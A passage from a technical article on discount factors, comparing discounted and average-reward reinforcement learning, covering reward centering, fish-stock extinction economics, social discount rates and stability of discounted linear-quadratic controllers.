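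Naik and colleagues answer that this gives too much importance to the early part of the system's run. In a continuing task, the system may never return to its starting states and may spend most of its time in very different ones. If the X and Y system starts in X and maximises its value there, it gains 0.58 units of discounted reward but gives up 0.05 units of reward every step, which adds up to 50,000 units over a million steps.

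The claim that discounting "is not an optimization problem" applies only to the usual state-by-state definition. Discounting does define an objective when the starting distribution is fixed. That objective is the right one if the process has a 10% chance of ending at each step, because the early steps then make up most of the run. Almost nobody would deliberately choose it for a system that runs for millions of steps.

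Average reward has weaknesses too. It ignores anything temporary, so it doesn't penalise delay. In the corridor problem of the previous section, a policy with a one-in-a-million chance of setting off at each step has the same average reward as one that sets off immediately.

The average can also jump when the policy hardly changes. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 at every step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. A policy that never breaks it has an average reward of 1. If the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking it at each step, the average is 0, because the machine is certain to break eventually. The discounted value at γ = 0.99 barely changes, from 100 to 99.99. The average is the better measure if the machine is meant to run forever. But if it will run for only 10,000 steps, it has a 99% chance of surviving them all, and an average of 0 is badly misleading. Such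 jumps also cause trouble for algorithms that improve a policy by small adjustments.

Methods that maximise average reward usually need assumptions about how the states connect. Some require that the system can get from any state to any other. Others require that every policy eventually settles into a single group of states, whatever the starting point. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that this second condition is NP-hard to check, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large problem, even with a complete model, and a learning system has only samples. Discounted methods need no such condition, because the contraction described in the first section guarantees convergence however the states connect.

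### Discounting that depends on the state

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, questions a different assumption, that one fixed γ can express any reasonable set of preferences. In his example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The agent can also jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Pitis assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps, then works out the rewards a three-state MDP would need to reproduce those utilities and that of the high path. At γ = 0.9, those rewards imply utilities of −30 for the low path and −20 for the middle one, which reverses their order. The same reversal happens at every γ below 1.

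To find out whether such preferences are irrational, Pitis starts from seven axioms. The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which allow numerical utilities for choices under risk. The other three concern time:

- Two policies that produce identical behaviour are equally good.
- If one plan is better than another before an action, it is still better just after the action, before its outcome is known.
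- If an agent follows a policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as n grows.

From these axioms he derives the rule

U(now) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × expected U(next)

where R is a reward and Γ is a discount factor that can differ from one state and action to another. The second of the three conditions on time does most of the work. It means that the utilities before and after an action rank all plans, including random mixtures of plans, in the same way. Expected utility theory then implies that one set of utilities equals the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The multiplier is Γ and the constant is R. Nothing forces Γ to be the same everywhere, and it can even exceed 1 for some actions, provided that discounting prevails in the long run. The cliff preferences satisfy all seven axioms.

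Average reward violates the last axiom. An agent that follows a good policy for any finite number of steps, even a billion, and then switches permanently to a bad one has the bad policy's average reward. Pitis's argument therefore doesn't support replacing a fixed γ with average reward.

He also shows that for any fixed γ below 1, there are rewards that make the right policy optimal and give it the right value in every state. Those rewards may still rank the other policies in the wrong order. A system that uses function approximation usually has to choose among those other policies, so it has the same problem as the system that can't tell X from Y. The axioms don't show a designer how to find Γ in practice, and Pitis reports no experiments with it.

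### Learning an average reward

Anton Schwartz proposed the first learning algorithm for average reward in 1993. A successor called Differential Q-learning, which Wan, Naik and Sutton introduced in 2021, is simple enough to state in full. Naik (2024), in *Demystifying Discounting*, sets it beside ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimated value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. The new algorithm stores one more number, R̄, its estimate of the average reward. At each step it does the following:

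1. It takes an action a in state s, usually the one with the highest Q and occasionally a random one, and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It calculates the error δ = r − R̄ + max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions available in s′.
3. It adds αδ to Q(s, a), where α is a small step size.
4. It adds βδ to R̄, where β is another small step size.

Ordinary Q-learning calculates δ = r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) and has no fourth step. The new rule drops the discount factor γ and subtracts R̄ instead. The subtraction keeps the undiscounted values from growing forever, and each Q then measures how much more or less than the average the system will collect after taking that action.

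For the pump in the first section, R̄ should settle at 8.64 units an hour. The estimated value of a working pump should be 13.64 higher than that of a broken one, which is the repair cost of 5 plus one hour's average earnings. Leaving a broken pump for another hour before repairing it should have an estimated value 8.64 lower than repairing it at once.

Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, compared Differential Q-learning, an average-reward method, with two discounted methods on tasks with requirements about behaviour over an infinite run. They never reset the system to a starting state. For each method and task, they tried 200 random combinations of settings, with 10 million steps of training each and discount factors between 0.99 and 0.99999. On many tasks, no combination worked for the discounted methods,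 while Differential Q-learning had some fully successful combinations on every task.

The rival methods differed in more than discounting. They translate requirements into rewards in a way that can create states from which the system can't return, so an unbroken run may never visit the states it needs to learn about. When Kazemi and colleagues allowed those methods to reset, all three found optimal policies on all ten benchmark tasks. The average-reward method, still without resets, was the fastest on three tasks and tied for fastest on a fourth. These results are good evidence that average-reward learning works without resets, but they only weakly support the claim that discounting caused the other methods' failures.

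### Reward centering

Subtracting the average can also help an algorithm that keeps its discount factor. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, start from a decomposition that goes back to Blackwell:

v(s) = r̄/(1 − γ) + ṽ(s) + e(s)

The first part is the same for every state. The second, ṽ(s), is the state's advantage or disadvantage relative to the average, and the third, e(s), is an error that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Only the last two parts help in choosing an action, but the first can be far larger.

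In their example, a system cycles through three states, A, B and C, and receives 3 each time it goes from A to B, so its average reward is 1. At γ = 0.9 the values of A, B and C are 11.07, 8.97 and 9.96. At γ = 0.99 they are about 101, 99 and 100. The difference between the best and worst states is still about 2, but an estimation error of 2% is enough to hide it. If the system first subtracts the average reward from each reward, the values become roughly 1, −1 and 0 at both discount factors.

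The learning rule is the one above with γ put back: δ = r − R̄ + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a). Naik and colleagues also tried a plain running average of the rewards for R̄. This works when the system learns about the policy it is following, but can fail when it learns about a different one. In one test, the policy under study had an average reward of 0.25, but the running average settled near 0.5 because the system was following a more rewarding policy. An error of k in R̄ shifts every value by k/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 the remaining offset was about 25 units, as large as with no centering. Updating R̄ with δ instead brought it much closer to 0.25.

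They then tested centered Q-learning on a queueing task, in which the system accepts or rejects jobs of four priorities depending on how many servers are free. The table shows the typical size of the learned values.

| Discount factor | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 0.51 |

Without centering, the values should grow about tenfold from each row to the next. The last figure is about half what that pattern predicts, which suggests that the estimates were still rising when training ended. Performance got worse at high discount factors without centering, but with centering it kept improving up to γ = 1 over a wide range of step sizes.

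Centering makes a high discount factor easier to use, but it doesn't fix the problems caused by a low one. Subtracting the same constant from every reward lowers the discounted value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. In the two-choice problem, a centered algorithm with γ = 0.8 would still go left. Centering also suits only continuing tasks. If a system loses 1 unit at every step until it reaches a goal, centering turns every reward into zero, so reaching the goal sooner no longer earns a higher return.

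### Results on larger tasks

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) ran a much larger test of four widely used deep-learning algorithms, DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO. They used 15 simulated robot tasks, such as walking or standing up, and measured how much more average reward each trained system earned than a random policy.

Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered this measure in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm. Some drops were tiny, but on one version of a humanoid robot task they ranged from 42% to 75%. On a swimming task, however, the measure rose by about 700% for TD3 and SAC. A longer horizon can therefore be valuable, but these algorithms usually lost more because learning became harder than they gained from looking further ahead. Adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies in a continuing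 task, but it made 59 of the 60 results worse. The decomposition predicts this, because at γ = 0.99 the change adds 10,000 to every value.

Reward centering improved most results, but typically by less than the averages that Wan and colleagues report. The medians below come from their results for the 15 tasks.

| Algorithm | Mean improvement | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 51% | 10% |
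| TD3 | 22% | 11% |
| SAC | 158% | 3% |
| PPO | 9% | 4% |

SAC's mean comes almost entirely from the swimming task, where centering raised the measure by 2,273%. Without that task, the mean is 7%. On six Atari games, centering improved DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, by 11% on average.

On these larger tasks, performance still fell as γ approached 1, but much less sharply with centering than without it. This differs from the queueing task. Wan and colleagues conclude that γ is still worth tuning.

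They also found that, without resets, a robot could get stuck in a poor position because the algorithm didn't explore enough to find a way out. When they returned the robots to a starting position at random, with a probability of at most 1% per step, SAC's result on the standing-up task improved by 201%. This problem has little to do with discounting, and changing the objective to average reward would not by itself solve it.

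## A fish stock and the owner's interest rate

Reward centering and average reward both assume that discounting is not part of what the designer wants. In economics it often is, because money received early can earn interest. This can justify destroying an asset that would have paid forever. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) studied when the owner of an animal population makes the most money by killing every animal. *The Economics of Extinction Revisited and Revised* (Swanson, 1994) describes this as the first economic model of extinction and the framework for most later analysis.

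Overfishing is easier to explain when anyone may fish, because any fish one crew leaves in the water are left for other crews to catch. Clark's result is more surprising because it applies to a single owner with no rivals.

### Selling everything now

Suppose a fish stock grows 4% a year, sells at a fixed price and costs nothing to catch. By catching only the growth, the owner can keep the stock at the same size and earn 4% of its sale value every year forever. At an interest rate of 10%, that income is worth 0.04/0.10 = 0.4 times the stock's sale value today. The owner sells the whole stock now because that brings in the full sale value.

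Keeping even a few fish loses the owner money. A fish left in the water for a year becomes 1.04 fish, which at 10% interest are worth 1.04/1.10, or 0.945, of a fish sold today. The same loss applies to every fish in every year. With yearly steps, 10% interest corresponds to a discount factor of 1/1.10, or 0.909, and the stock is worth keeping only if the factor is above 1/1.04, or 0.962.

The result also depends on the price staying fixed. If the owner expects the price to rise by more than 5.8% a year, the stock's growth and the rising price together return more than bank interest, so the owner leaves the fish in the water.

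Jeremy Cherfas, who reported on meetings of the International Whaling Commission, couldn't understand why whalers had nearly wiped out the whales they made their living from until he read Clark. Cherfas sums up the reason as "money in the bank grows faster than whales in the sea".

### Clark's model

A real population can't grow by 4% a year forever, because food and space run out. Catching the last few fish may also cost more than they are worth. The standard form of Clark's model includes both effects:

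- A stock of x fish grows by G(x) fish a year. Growth is zero when there are no fish, and zero again when the water holds as many as it can support.
- A fish sells for a fixed price p and costs c(x) to catch. The cost rises as fish become scarce. The profit per fish is m(x) = p − c(x).
- The owner can catch fish as fast as they like and wants the highest total profit, discounted at a rate ρ.

Let W(x) be the profit from catching all x fish at once, allowing for the rising cost as the stock shrinks. Integration by parts turns the total discounted profit into W(starting stock) plus the discounted sum, over all future time, of

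m(x)G(x) − ρW(x)

The first part, m(x)G(x), is the yearly profit from catching only the growth. The second, ρW(x), is the yearly interest the owner would earn by selling off the stock and banking the money. The best plan is to bring the stock to the size that makes the difference largest and hold it there.

With no fish left, the difference is zero. Extinction is therefore the most profitable policy when two conditions hold:

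1. Catching the last fish doesn't make a loss, so p is at least c(0).
2. At every stock size, the interest on the sale value is greater than the profit from catching the growth, so ρW(x) > m(x)G(x).

If catching fish is free, the second condition only requires the discount rate ρ to be above the stock's fastest percentage growth rate. Catching costs raise this threshold because the last fish add little profit. If these costs level off as the stock gets larger, a discount rate of twice the fastest growth rate is always enough.

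Even a discount rate below the threshold affects how many fish survive. In the next table, catching fish costs nothing, and a stock of x fish grows by 0.04x(1 − x/100,000) fish a year. The growth rate is close to 4% when fish are few and falls to zero at 100,000 fish.

| Discount rate per year | Most profitable stock | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 37,500 | 938 |
| 2% | 25,000 | 750 |
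| 3% | 12,500 | 438 |
| 4% or more | 0 | 0 |

Fishing costs can change this outcome. Suppose the cost of catching a fish is inversely proportional to the stock and equals the price of a fish when 10,000 remain. At a discount rate of 10%, the most profitable stock is then about 14,700 fish instead of none. No discount rate would push it below 10,000, because the owner would lose money on each fish caught below that level.

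Sinn (1982) points out that Clark and his co-author Munro had stressed that such extra conditions were needed. Smith had reached a similar result, in which extinction depended only on a low growth rate. Sinn corrected one assumption in Smith's model and found that even a species that grows very slowly should survive.

The size of the starting stock can also matter. In Clark's model, the profit on a fish doesn't depend on how many others the owner sells that year. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, drop this assumption, which would fail if selling more fish lowered the price. They show that an interest rate above the growth rate then makes extinction optimal only for small starting stocks. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, considers species that can't recover once their numbers fall below some minimum.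 If the starting stock of such a species is small enough, extinction is the most profitable policy at any discount rate, even for a very patient owner.

### Why the bank matters

In the simple example, the owner who sells the whole stock is better off in every later year, because the proceeds earn 10% of the stock's value a year, while fishing would have earned 4%.

This holds more generally. Suppose an owner banks every reward at an interest rate i and checks the balance after T years. A reward r received in year t has grown to r(1 + i)^(T−t) by then. Since γ = 1/(1 + i), the final balance is

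(1 + i)^T × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Because the multiplier at the front is the same for every policy, the policy with the highest discounted sum ends with the most money. The owner gives up a return by keeping the fish. Economists call this an opportunity cost, and it is a good reason to discount.

A learning system with an artificial discount factor has no bank where the proceeds from selling the stock could earn interest. The table shows what each policy has produced after a century, in units of the stock's original sale value. The fishing column includes the value of the stock, which is still there.

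| | Sell everything now | Catch the growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| Proceeds banked at 10% | 13,781 | 5,513 |
| No bank | 1 | 5 |

In the top row, fishing produces 0.4 times as much as selling out, which matches the discounted values. In the bottom row, it produces five times as much. A system trained with γ = 0.909 would sell out in both cases, because its discounted values are still 1 for selling out and 0.4 for fishing. Without a bank, it would earn no interest to make up for the lost catch, so over a million yearly steps it would collect 1 unit of reward instead of 40,000.

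An interest rate belongs in a system's goal if somebody can reinvest the rewards at that rate. A trading program's owner, for example, can reinvest the money it earns. The same may be true of a warehouse robot's owner, if faster deliveries bring in income sooner. The rate should be what the owner's money earns, probably a few per cent a year.

The argument also assumes that money can replace what the owner gave up. If every fishery sold its entire stock, money in the bank could no longer buy fish. Health raises a similar difficulty because people can't trade or save it as they can money, as Hayden Holmes points out in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. He adds that many people would accept slightly worse health today for better health later in life.

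The other argument for an interest rate is time preference. If people would rather have a reward sooner, even when waiting has no other disadvantage, a designer who wants to serve them should include that preference. Governments also have to decide whether to include it when they compare costs today with benefits decades away.

### The Ramsey rule

Many governments set a "social discount rate" for public projects. In the terms used here, it is an interest rate per one-year step, so 3% means a yearly discount factor of 1/1.03, or 0.971. The usual starting point is the Ramsey rule, named after Frank Ramsey:

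social discount rate = δ + μg

- δ is the rate of pure time preference. It measures how much less wellbeing counts for each year of delay, for no reason other than the delay.
- g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.
- μ is the elasticity of marginal utility, the percentage by which an extra pound loses value to a person whose consumption rises by 1%.

The product μg reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future and so gain less from an extra pound. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommends δ = 0.5%, μ = 1.25 and g = 1.5% for the UK. With this μ, an extra pound counts 2.4 times as much for one person as for another with twice the income. After a century of 1.5% growth, consumption per person is 4.4 times as high. This growth reduces the weight of an extra pound to about 16% of what it is today, whereas pure time preference alone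 would reduce it to 61%.

If people became poorer instead, μg would be negative and an extra pound would count for more in the future than now. Freeman and Groom therefore subtract 0.5 percentage points for the chance of severe economic disasters. This gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%.

Little of this applies to most learning systems. A delivered packet is just as valuable after the network has delivered millions of others, so μg has no counterpart unless the designer has a reason to add one.

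### Market rates and ethical rates

Economists disagree about whether to build the rate from ethical judgements in this way or take it from financial markets.

The argument for market rates is the same as the fish owner's. If a public project returns 1% a year and other investments of equal risk return 4%, the government could invest elsewhere and leave future people with more money. This mattered in practice in the UK in the early 1970s, when, according to Freeman and Groom, nationalised industries were earning lower returns than private companies. Market rates also come from observed behaviour, whereas the terms of the Ramsey rule are hard to measure.

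Those who prefer the ethical approach can reply that future people will be richer only if somebody actually invests the money and passes it on. People not yet born also have no say in today's interest rates, which depend on what living savers and borrowers want. Financial conditions can distort these rates too. Freeman and Groom attribute an earlier gap between market yields and the UK's official rate partly to central banks' bond purchases.

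Even economists who accept the ethical approach disagree about δ. Some say it should be zero because a person's wellbeing shouldn't count for less just because they were born later. They also say that questions of fairness should be treated separately. Others favour a positive value, but there is little good evidence about what the public wants. Freeman and Groom keep 0.5%, partly on expert opinion, and recommend also reporting undiscounted costs and benefits for projects that affect several generations.

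For safe investments, the two approaches currently give similar rates in the UK. Government bonds protected against inflation yield about 2% a year, close to the 1.875% from the Ramsey rule, and Freeman and Groom settle on 2%. The approaches differ more on how much to add for the risk of a typical public project. The market evidence suggests 1.9 percentage points, while the welfare model suggests only 0.5. Freeman and Groom add 1, for a total of 3%.

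The full market-based rate would therefore be about 3.9%, and the welfare-based rate about 2.4%. The choice of rate makes little difference over ten years, but a benefit a century away is worth more than four times as much at the lower rate. Freeman and Groom call long-term appraisals "hypersensitive" to this choice.

Uncertainty about future growth is a reason to use lower rates for the distant future. Suppose the right rate is either 1% or 5% forever, with equal probability. A benefit one year away has an average weight of 0.971, equivalent to a rate of 3.0%. At 100 years the average weight is 0.189, equivalent to 1.7% a year, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing by then. An unknown chance of ending has the same effect, as described in the first section.

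### Official rates in 2026

From 2003 until 2026, the UK's main discount rate was 3.5%. It combined δ = 0.5%, μ = 1 and g = 2% with an extra 1% for catastrophes and other risks, such as projects becoming obsolete. The UK didn't specify how much each risk contributed. If the whole 1% were a yearly chance that society ends, society would have only a 37% chance of lasting a century. Freeman and Groom keep the 1% but reinterpret it as compensation for the chance that a project's benefits come mainly when the economy is doing well. They recommend a total rate of 1.5% for projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness.

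In September 2026, the Treasury announced a cut in the main rate to 3%, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment*. The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reports that the chancellor confirmed the change in the Budget. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and committed to reviewing the rate every five years.

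The UK also lowers its rate for the distant future. Under its old schedule, HM Treasury used 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that. Freeman and Groom recommend 3%, 2.5% and 2.25% for the same periods for standard projects, with a separate analysis of welfare for anything beyond about 125 years. A £100 benefit a century from now is worth £5.08 today under the old schedule and £7.78 under the recommended one.

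The US Office of Management and Budget publishes discount rates taken from forecasts of the interest on government debt. After removing inflation, the 2026 rates are 1.1% for three-year projects, 1.6% for ten years and 2.0% for 20 or 30 years (OMB, 2026). Longer projects may use the 30-year rate. These rates apply to cost-effectiveness studies and lease-or-buy decisions, but not to regulations or the benefit-cost analysis of public investment.

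## Controlling an unstable machine

Under heavy discounting, a controller can have the lowest possible discounted cost and still let a small error grow without limit. The machine may then fall over.

Consider a machine that balances on two wheels. Its state x is its lean from upright, in degrees. At each step, a motor applies a correction u, and the lean becomes

next x = a·x + u

where a is above 1. With a = 1.05, the lean grows by 5% a step if the motor does nothing. These dynamics are linear, meaning that doubling both the lean and the correction doubles the next lean. A real machine behaves this way only near upright.

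A feedback controller chooses the correction u from the current state x. The simplest kind uses u = −k·x, where k is a fixed number called the gain. Each step then multiplies the lean by m = a − k. If m is between −1 and 1, the lean shrinks towards zero and the machine is stable, but if m is above 1, the lean keeps growing.

To choose a gain, the engineer assigns each step a penalty of q·x² + u². The first term penalises leaning, the second penalises motor effort, and q sets the balance between them. The discounted linear-quadratic problem is to find the controller with the lowest discounted total penalty. Engineers call the solution a linear quadratic regulator, or LQR.

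### The optimal gain

Doubling the starting lean quadruples every cost, so the lowest possible total from a lean of x is P·x² for some number P. This total equals the cost now plus γ times the total from the next step on:

P·x² = minimum over u of [q·x² + u² + γP(a·x + u)²]

The minimum is where the derivative with respect to u is zero, so u + γP(a·x + u) = 0. This gives

u = −γaP·x/(1 + γP)

next x = a·x/(1 + γP)

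Putting this correction back into the first equation gives

P = q + γa²P/(1 + γP)

This is a quadratic equation with one positive solution. The multiplier under the optimal controller is a/(1 + γP), which falls as γ rises. It is exactly 1 when γP = a − 1. In that case P = q + a(a − 1), so the critical discount factor is

γ* = (a − 1)/(q + a(a − 1))

Below γ*, the optimal controller lets the lean grow. For a = 1.05 and q = 0.001, γ* is 0.05/0.0535, or about 0.935. The table shows how a lean of 1 degree changes under the optimal controller.

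| Discount factor γ | Change in lean per step | Lean after 1,000 steps (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +4.3% | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 0.9 | +2.3% | 5.2 × 10⁹ |
| 0.95 | −1.3% | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.99 | −4.7% | 8.8 × 10⁻²² |
| 1 | −5.6% | 8.5 × 10⁻²⁶ |

A real machine would hit the ground long before its lean reached five billion degrees. At γ = 0.9, a lean of 0.1 degrees reaches 10 degrees after about 206 steps.

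The discounted cost does not reflect this. At γ = 0.9, the runaway controller has a total cost of 0.030 for a starting lean of 1 degree. The controller designed at γ = 0.99, which keeps the machine upright, has a cost of 0.057 by the same measure, nearly twice as high.

### Why growth costs so little

At γ = 0.9, the lean grows by 2.3% a step, so its cost, which is proportional to the square of the lean, grows by 4.6%. The weight on that cost falls by 10% a step, so each step's discounted cost is 5.9% lower than the last. By step 206 the lean is 100 times its starting size and its cost is 10,000 times as high. But the weight is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so that step adds about four millionths of what the first step added.

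The total discounted cost is finite whenever γm² is below 1, so at γ = 0.9 the lean can grow by up to 5.4% a step. This machine's lean grows by only 5% a step without control, so its discounted cost is finite, at 0.129, even if the motor never runs. Without discounting, any controller that lets the lean keep growing has an infinite cost.

There is another way to see this. Multiply the state and the correction at step t by γ^(t/2). The rescaled lean follows

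next x = √γ × (a·x + u)

and its undiscounted cost equals the discounted cost of the original machine. Perdomo, Umenberger and Simchowitz (2021), in *Stabilizing Dynamical Systems via Policy Gradient Methods*, describe this equivalence as folklore among control researchers. At γ = 0.9, the rescaled machine has a multiplier of 1.05 × √0.9, or 0.996, so it returns to upright without any help. The engineer has found the best controller for this damped machine and then connected it to the real one. You, Molu and Abraham (2025), in *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?*, prove the corresponding result for continuous time and interpret discounting as controlling a more stable system.

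A larger penalty on leaning, q, helps by lowering the critical discount factor, which is 0.8 at q = 0.01 and 0.33 at q = 0.1. As q approaches zero, the critical factor rises toward 1/a, or 0.952.

However, changing the costs doesn't make a low γ work for every machine. Perdomo and colleagues consider a machine with two state variables. Without control, one disappears after a single step and the other doubles at each step. They prove that for any choice of costs and any γ below 1/4, the motor can affect the variables in a way that makes the optimal controller leave the machine unstable, even though a stabilising controller exists. For example, each correction to the doubling variable might also disturb the other one. If that disturbance is large enough, it adds so much cost that the optimal corrections are too small to stop the doubling.

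### When control destabilises a stable machine

The balancing machine was unstable to begin with. An example from de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, is more surprising because the machine needs no controller. Its two state variables follow

next x₁ = −0.97x₁ + 2u

next x₂ = 3.88x₁ + 0.97x₂ − u

and each step costs 2x₁² + 3x₂² + 5u². With u = 0, both variables eventually shrink by 3% a step. But for every γ from 0.02 to 0.12, the optimal controller makes the system unstable. Below 0.02, the corrections are too weak to do this, and above 0.12 the later costs count for enough to prevent it.

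At γ = 0.05, the numerical solution is approximately the controller u = 0.133x₁ + 0.017x₂. Under this controller, the state grows by 2.6% per step, or roughly 10¹¹-fold in 1,000 steps.

Suppose x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The correction of 0.017 lowers x₂ by 0.017 at the next step, which reduces the cost there. It also raises x₁ to 0.034, which adds about 0.13 to x₂ one step later. At γ = 0.05, costs two steps away have a twentieth of the weight of costs one step away, so the correction lowers the discounted cost even though it adds more cost at the second step than it saves at the first.

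Few engineers would choose a factor as low as 0.05, but the first example shows that instability can occur at much higher values. In the second example, raising γ from 0.01 to 0.05 makes a stable system unstable. A small increase in γ can therefore make the policy worse, as in the earlier choice between actions A, B and C.

### Testing for stability

An engineer with an accurate model can test whether the controlled machine is stable by calculating its multipliers and checking that they all have magnitude less than 1. A learning system may have only an estimate of the value function V, the discounted cost from each state. Researchers have therefore looked for stability tests that use V.

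The usual approach is to find a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and lower after every step. If such a function exists, the state must approach the target. Without discounting, V itself is a Lyapunov function, because each step uses up some of the remaining cost. With discounting, V(now) = cost now + γV(next), so V falls only if

cost now > (1 − γ) × V(now)

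To pass the test at γ = 0.9, the current step must make up more than 10% of the discounted total. For the balancing machine it makes up 5.9%, so the controller fails. At γ = 0.99 the threshold drops to 1% and the current step makes up 10%, so the controller passes.

With a single state variable, this test is exact. With more variables, V can rise for a few steps even though the state eventually decays to zero, so many stable controllers fail the test. The next table gives the results de Brusse and colleagues report for their example.

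| Condition | Values of γ for which it guarantees stability |
|---|---|
| Older test: V falls at every step | 0.97 to 1 |
| New test | 0.30 to 1 |
| New exact condition | below 0.02 and above 0.12 |

The new test doesn't require V to fall. Its proof assumes that some multiplier is at least 1 in size and derives a contradiction. Applying the test requires V, the costs and a description of how the motor affects the state, but no description of how the state evolves without control.

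The exact condition is that the controller is stable if and only if adding some quadratic correction to V produces a Lyapunov function. Earlier methods allowed only corrections that are never negative, but this one can be negative in some states. Checking the condition requires a full model of the controlled machine, which an engineer could use to calculate the multipliers directly.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, found a similar gap in a problem with one state variable, where a = 2 and q = 1. The formula for γ* gives 1/3, which matches their figure. An earlier test by Postoyan and colleagues guarantees stability only for discount factors above 0.809. That test relies on the undiscounted cost, which can be much larger than the discounted one.

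Long and colleagues instead require a weighted average of the Lyapunov function over several future steps to be lower than its present value. Using two steps lowers the guaranteed threshold to 0.623, and more steps bring it closer to 1/3. They also used this approach, with a neural network supplying the correction to V, to confirm that policies trained by reinforcement learning stabilize simulated nonlinear machines.

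All of these tests except the exact condition can reject a stable controller. In the two-variable example, an engineer who relied on the older test might raise γ to 0.97 when 0.13 would have been enough to make the system stable.

### Stable controllers at the same discount factor

Raising γ isn't always an option. De Brusse and colleagues note that the problem may fix γ, or that a small γ may let a learning system work with less data. For these cases, they keep the discounted cost but require the real machine to be stable, and they offer two ways to find a suitable gain.

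The first method minimises an upper limit on the discounted cost from a chosen starting state, subject to stability. The second searches for the stabilising gain closest to the optimal one. Both reduce to convex optimisation problems, which standard software solves reliably.

In the two-variable example, both methods gave a stable controller at every γ. The first method's controller had a discounted cost up to 30% higher than that of the optimal controller, which makes the machine unstable. The second method's was less than 0.1% higher, so allowing instability reduces the discounted cost very little in this example. Results were similar from 16 other starting states.

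A third method improves a stabilising gain in rounds. In each round, it calculates the gain that a standard improvement step would choose, then moves only part of the way there so that the machine stays stable. The discounted cost never rises between rounds. At γ = 0.1, the cost was close to that of the unstable optimum after about 40 rounds.

Stability can raise the discounted cost by more in other problems. For the balancing machine at γ = 0.9, a multiplier of 0.999 gives a discounted cost of 0.0354, 19% above the optimum. A lower multiplier raises the cost further.

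This controller is barely stable. It takes 693 steps to halve the lean, while the controller designed at γ = 0.99 takes about 14. A small error in the engineer's estimate of *a* could also push the multiplier above 1. The stability requirement prevents runaway growth in the model, but the design still gives little weight to later steps. If γ = 0.9 is only a training factor, a higher value is better.

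### Raising the discount factor in stages

A high discount factor makes it harder to find a starting controller when the engineer has no model of the machine. Policy gradient methods start with some gain, estimate how small changes to it affect the cost, and move it in the direction that lowers the cost. This works only if the starting gain has a finite cost, so at γ = 1 the engineer must already have a controller that stabilises the machine.

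A low γ offers a way to start. Perdomo and colleagues begin with a γ so small that doing nothing has a finite cost, and then raise it in stages, a procedure they call discount annealing. For the balancing machine, doing nothing has a finite cost when γ is below 1/a², or 0.907. Three stages are enough:

1. At γ = 0.9, start with no correction at all. The best gain gives a multiplier of 1.0226, so the lean still grows, but more slowly than before.
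2. This gain has a finite cost for any γ below 1/1.0226², or 0.956. Raise γ to 0.95 and start from this gain. The best gain now gives a multiplier of 0.987, and the machine is stable.
3. Raise γ to 1 and start from the second gain. The multiplier falls to 0.944.

The controller from the first stage would be useless by itself, but it provides a starting point for the second.

A learning system doesn't know its multiplier, so it needs another way to decide how far to raise γ. For the balancing machine, the present gain still has a finite cost at a new factor γ′ if

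γ′ < γ × P/(P − c)

where P is the total discounted cost from a lean of 1 degree and c is the cost of the first step. The system can estimate both by running the machine. In the first stage, P is 0.0297 and c is 0.0017, which gives the same limit of 0.956. *Model-Free Output Feedback Stabilization via Policy Gradient Methods* (2026) proves a rule of the same form for controllers that receive only some measurements of the state. Because the true cost is unknown, its algorithm uses twice the estimated cost, which makes the increases in γ smaller and safer.

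This approach can require a lot of data when there are many state variables. In *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation*, Toso, Ye and Anderson (2025) reduce the amount by controlling only the part of the state that doesn't settle by itself. A large machine may have dozens of variables but only a few independent patterns of motion that grow. The algorithm first estimates the "unstable subspace", the directions in which those patterns lie, from data on how the machine moves without control. It then raises γ in stages while adjusting only the gains for those directions.

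With n state variables and ℓ unstable patterns, the number of test runs in the staged part grows with ℓ² instead of n². Toso and colleagues tested this on a cart that balances a pole. They used a linear model with four variables and added 26 stable ones. Three patterns needed control. The fastest grew by a factor of 2.12 at each step, so doing nothing had a finite cost for γ below about 0.22, and they started at γ = 0.1. Their algorithm reached γ = 1 after about 200 iterations, while the method that controls all 30 variables took about 1,200.

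This was a favourable test because the added variables interacted with the cart and pole only through the shared motor. The method also requires an upper limit on the fastest growth and the ability to start the machine in chosen states. These conditions are easy to meet in a simulator but may be hard with real equipment.

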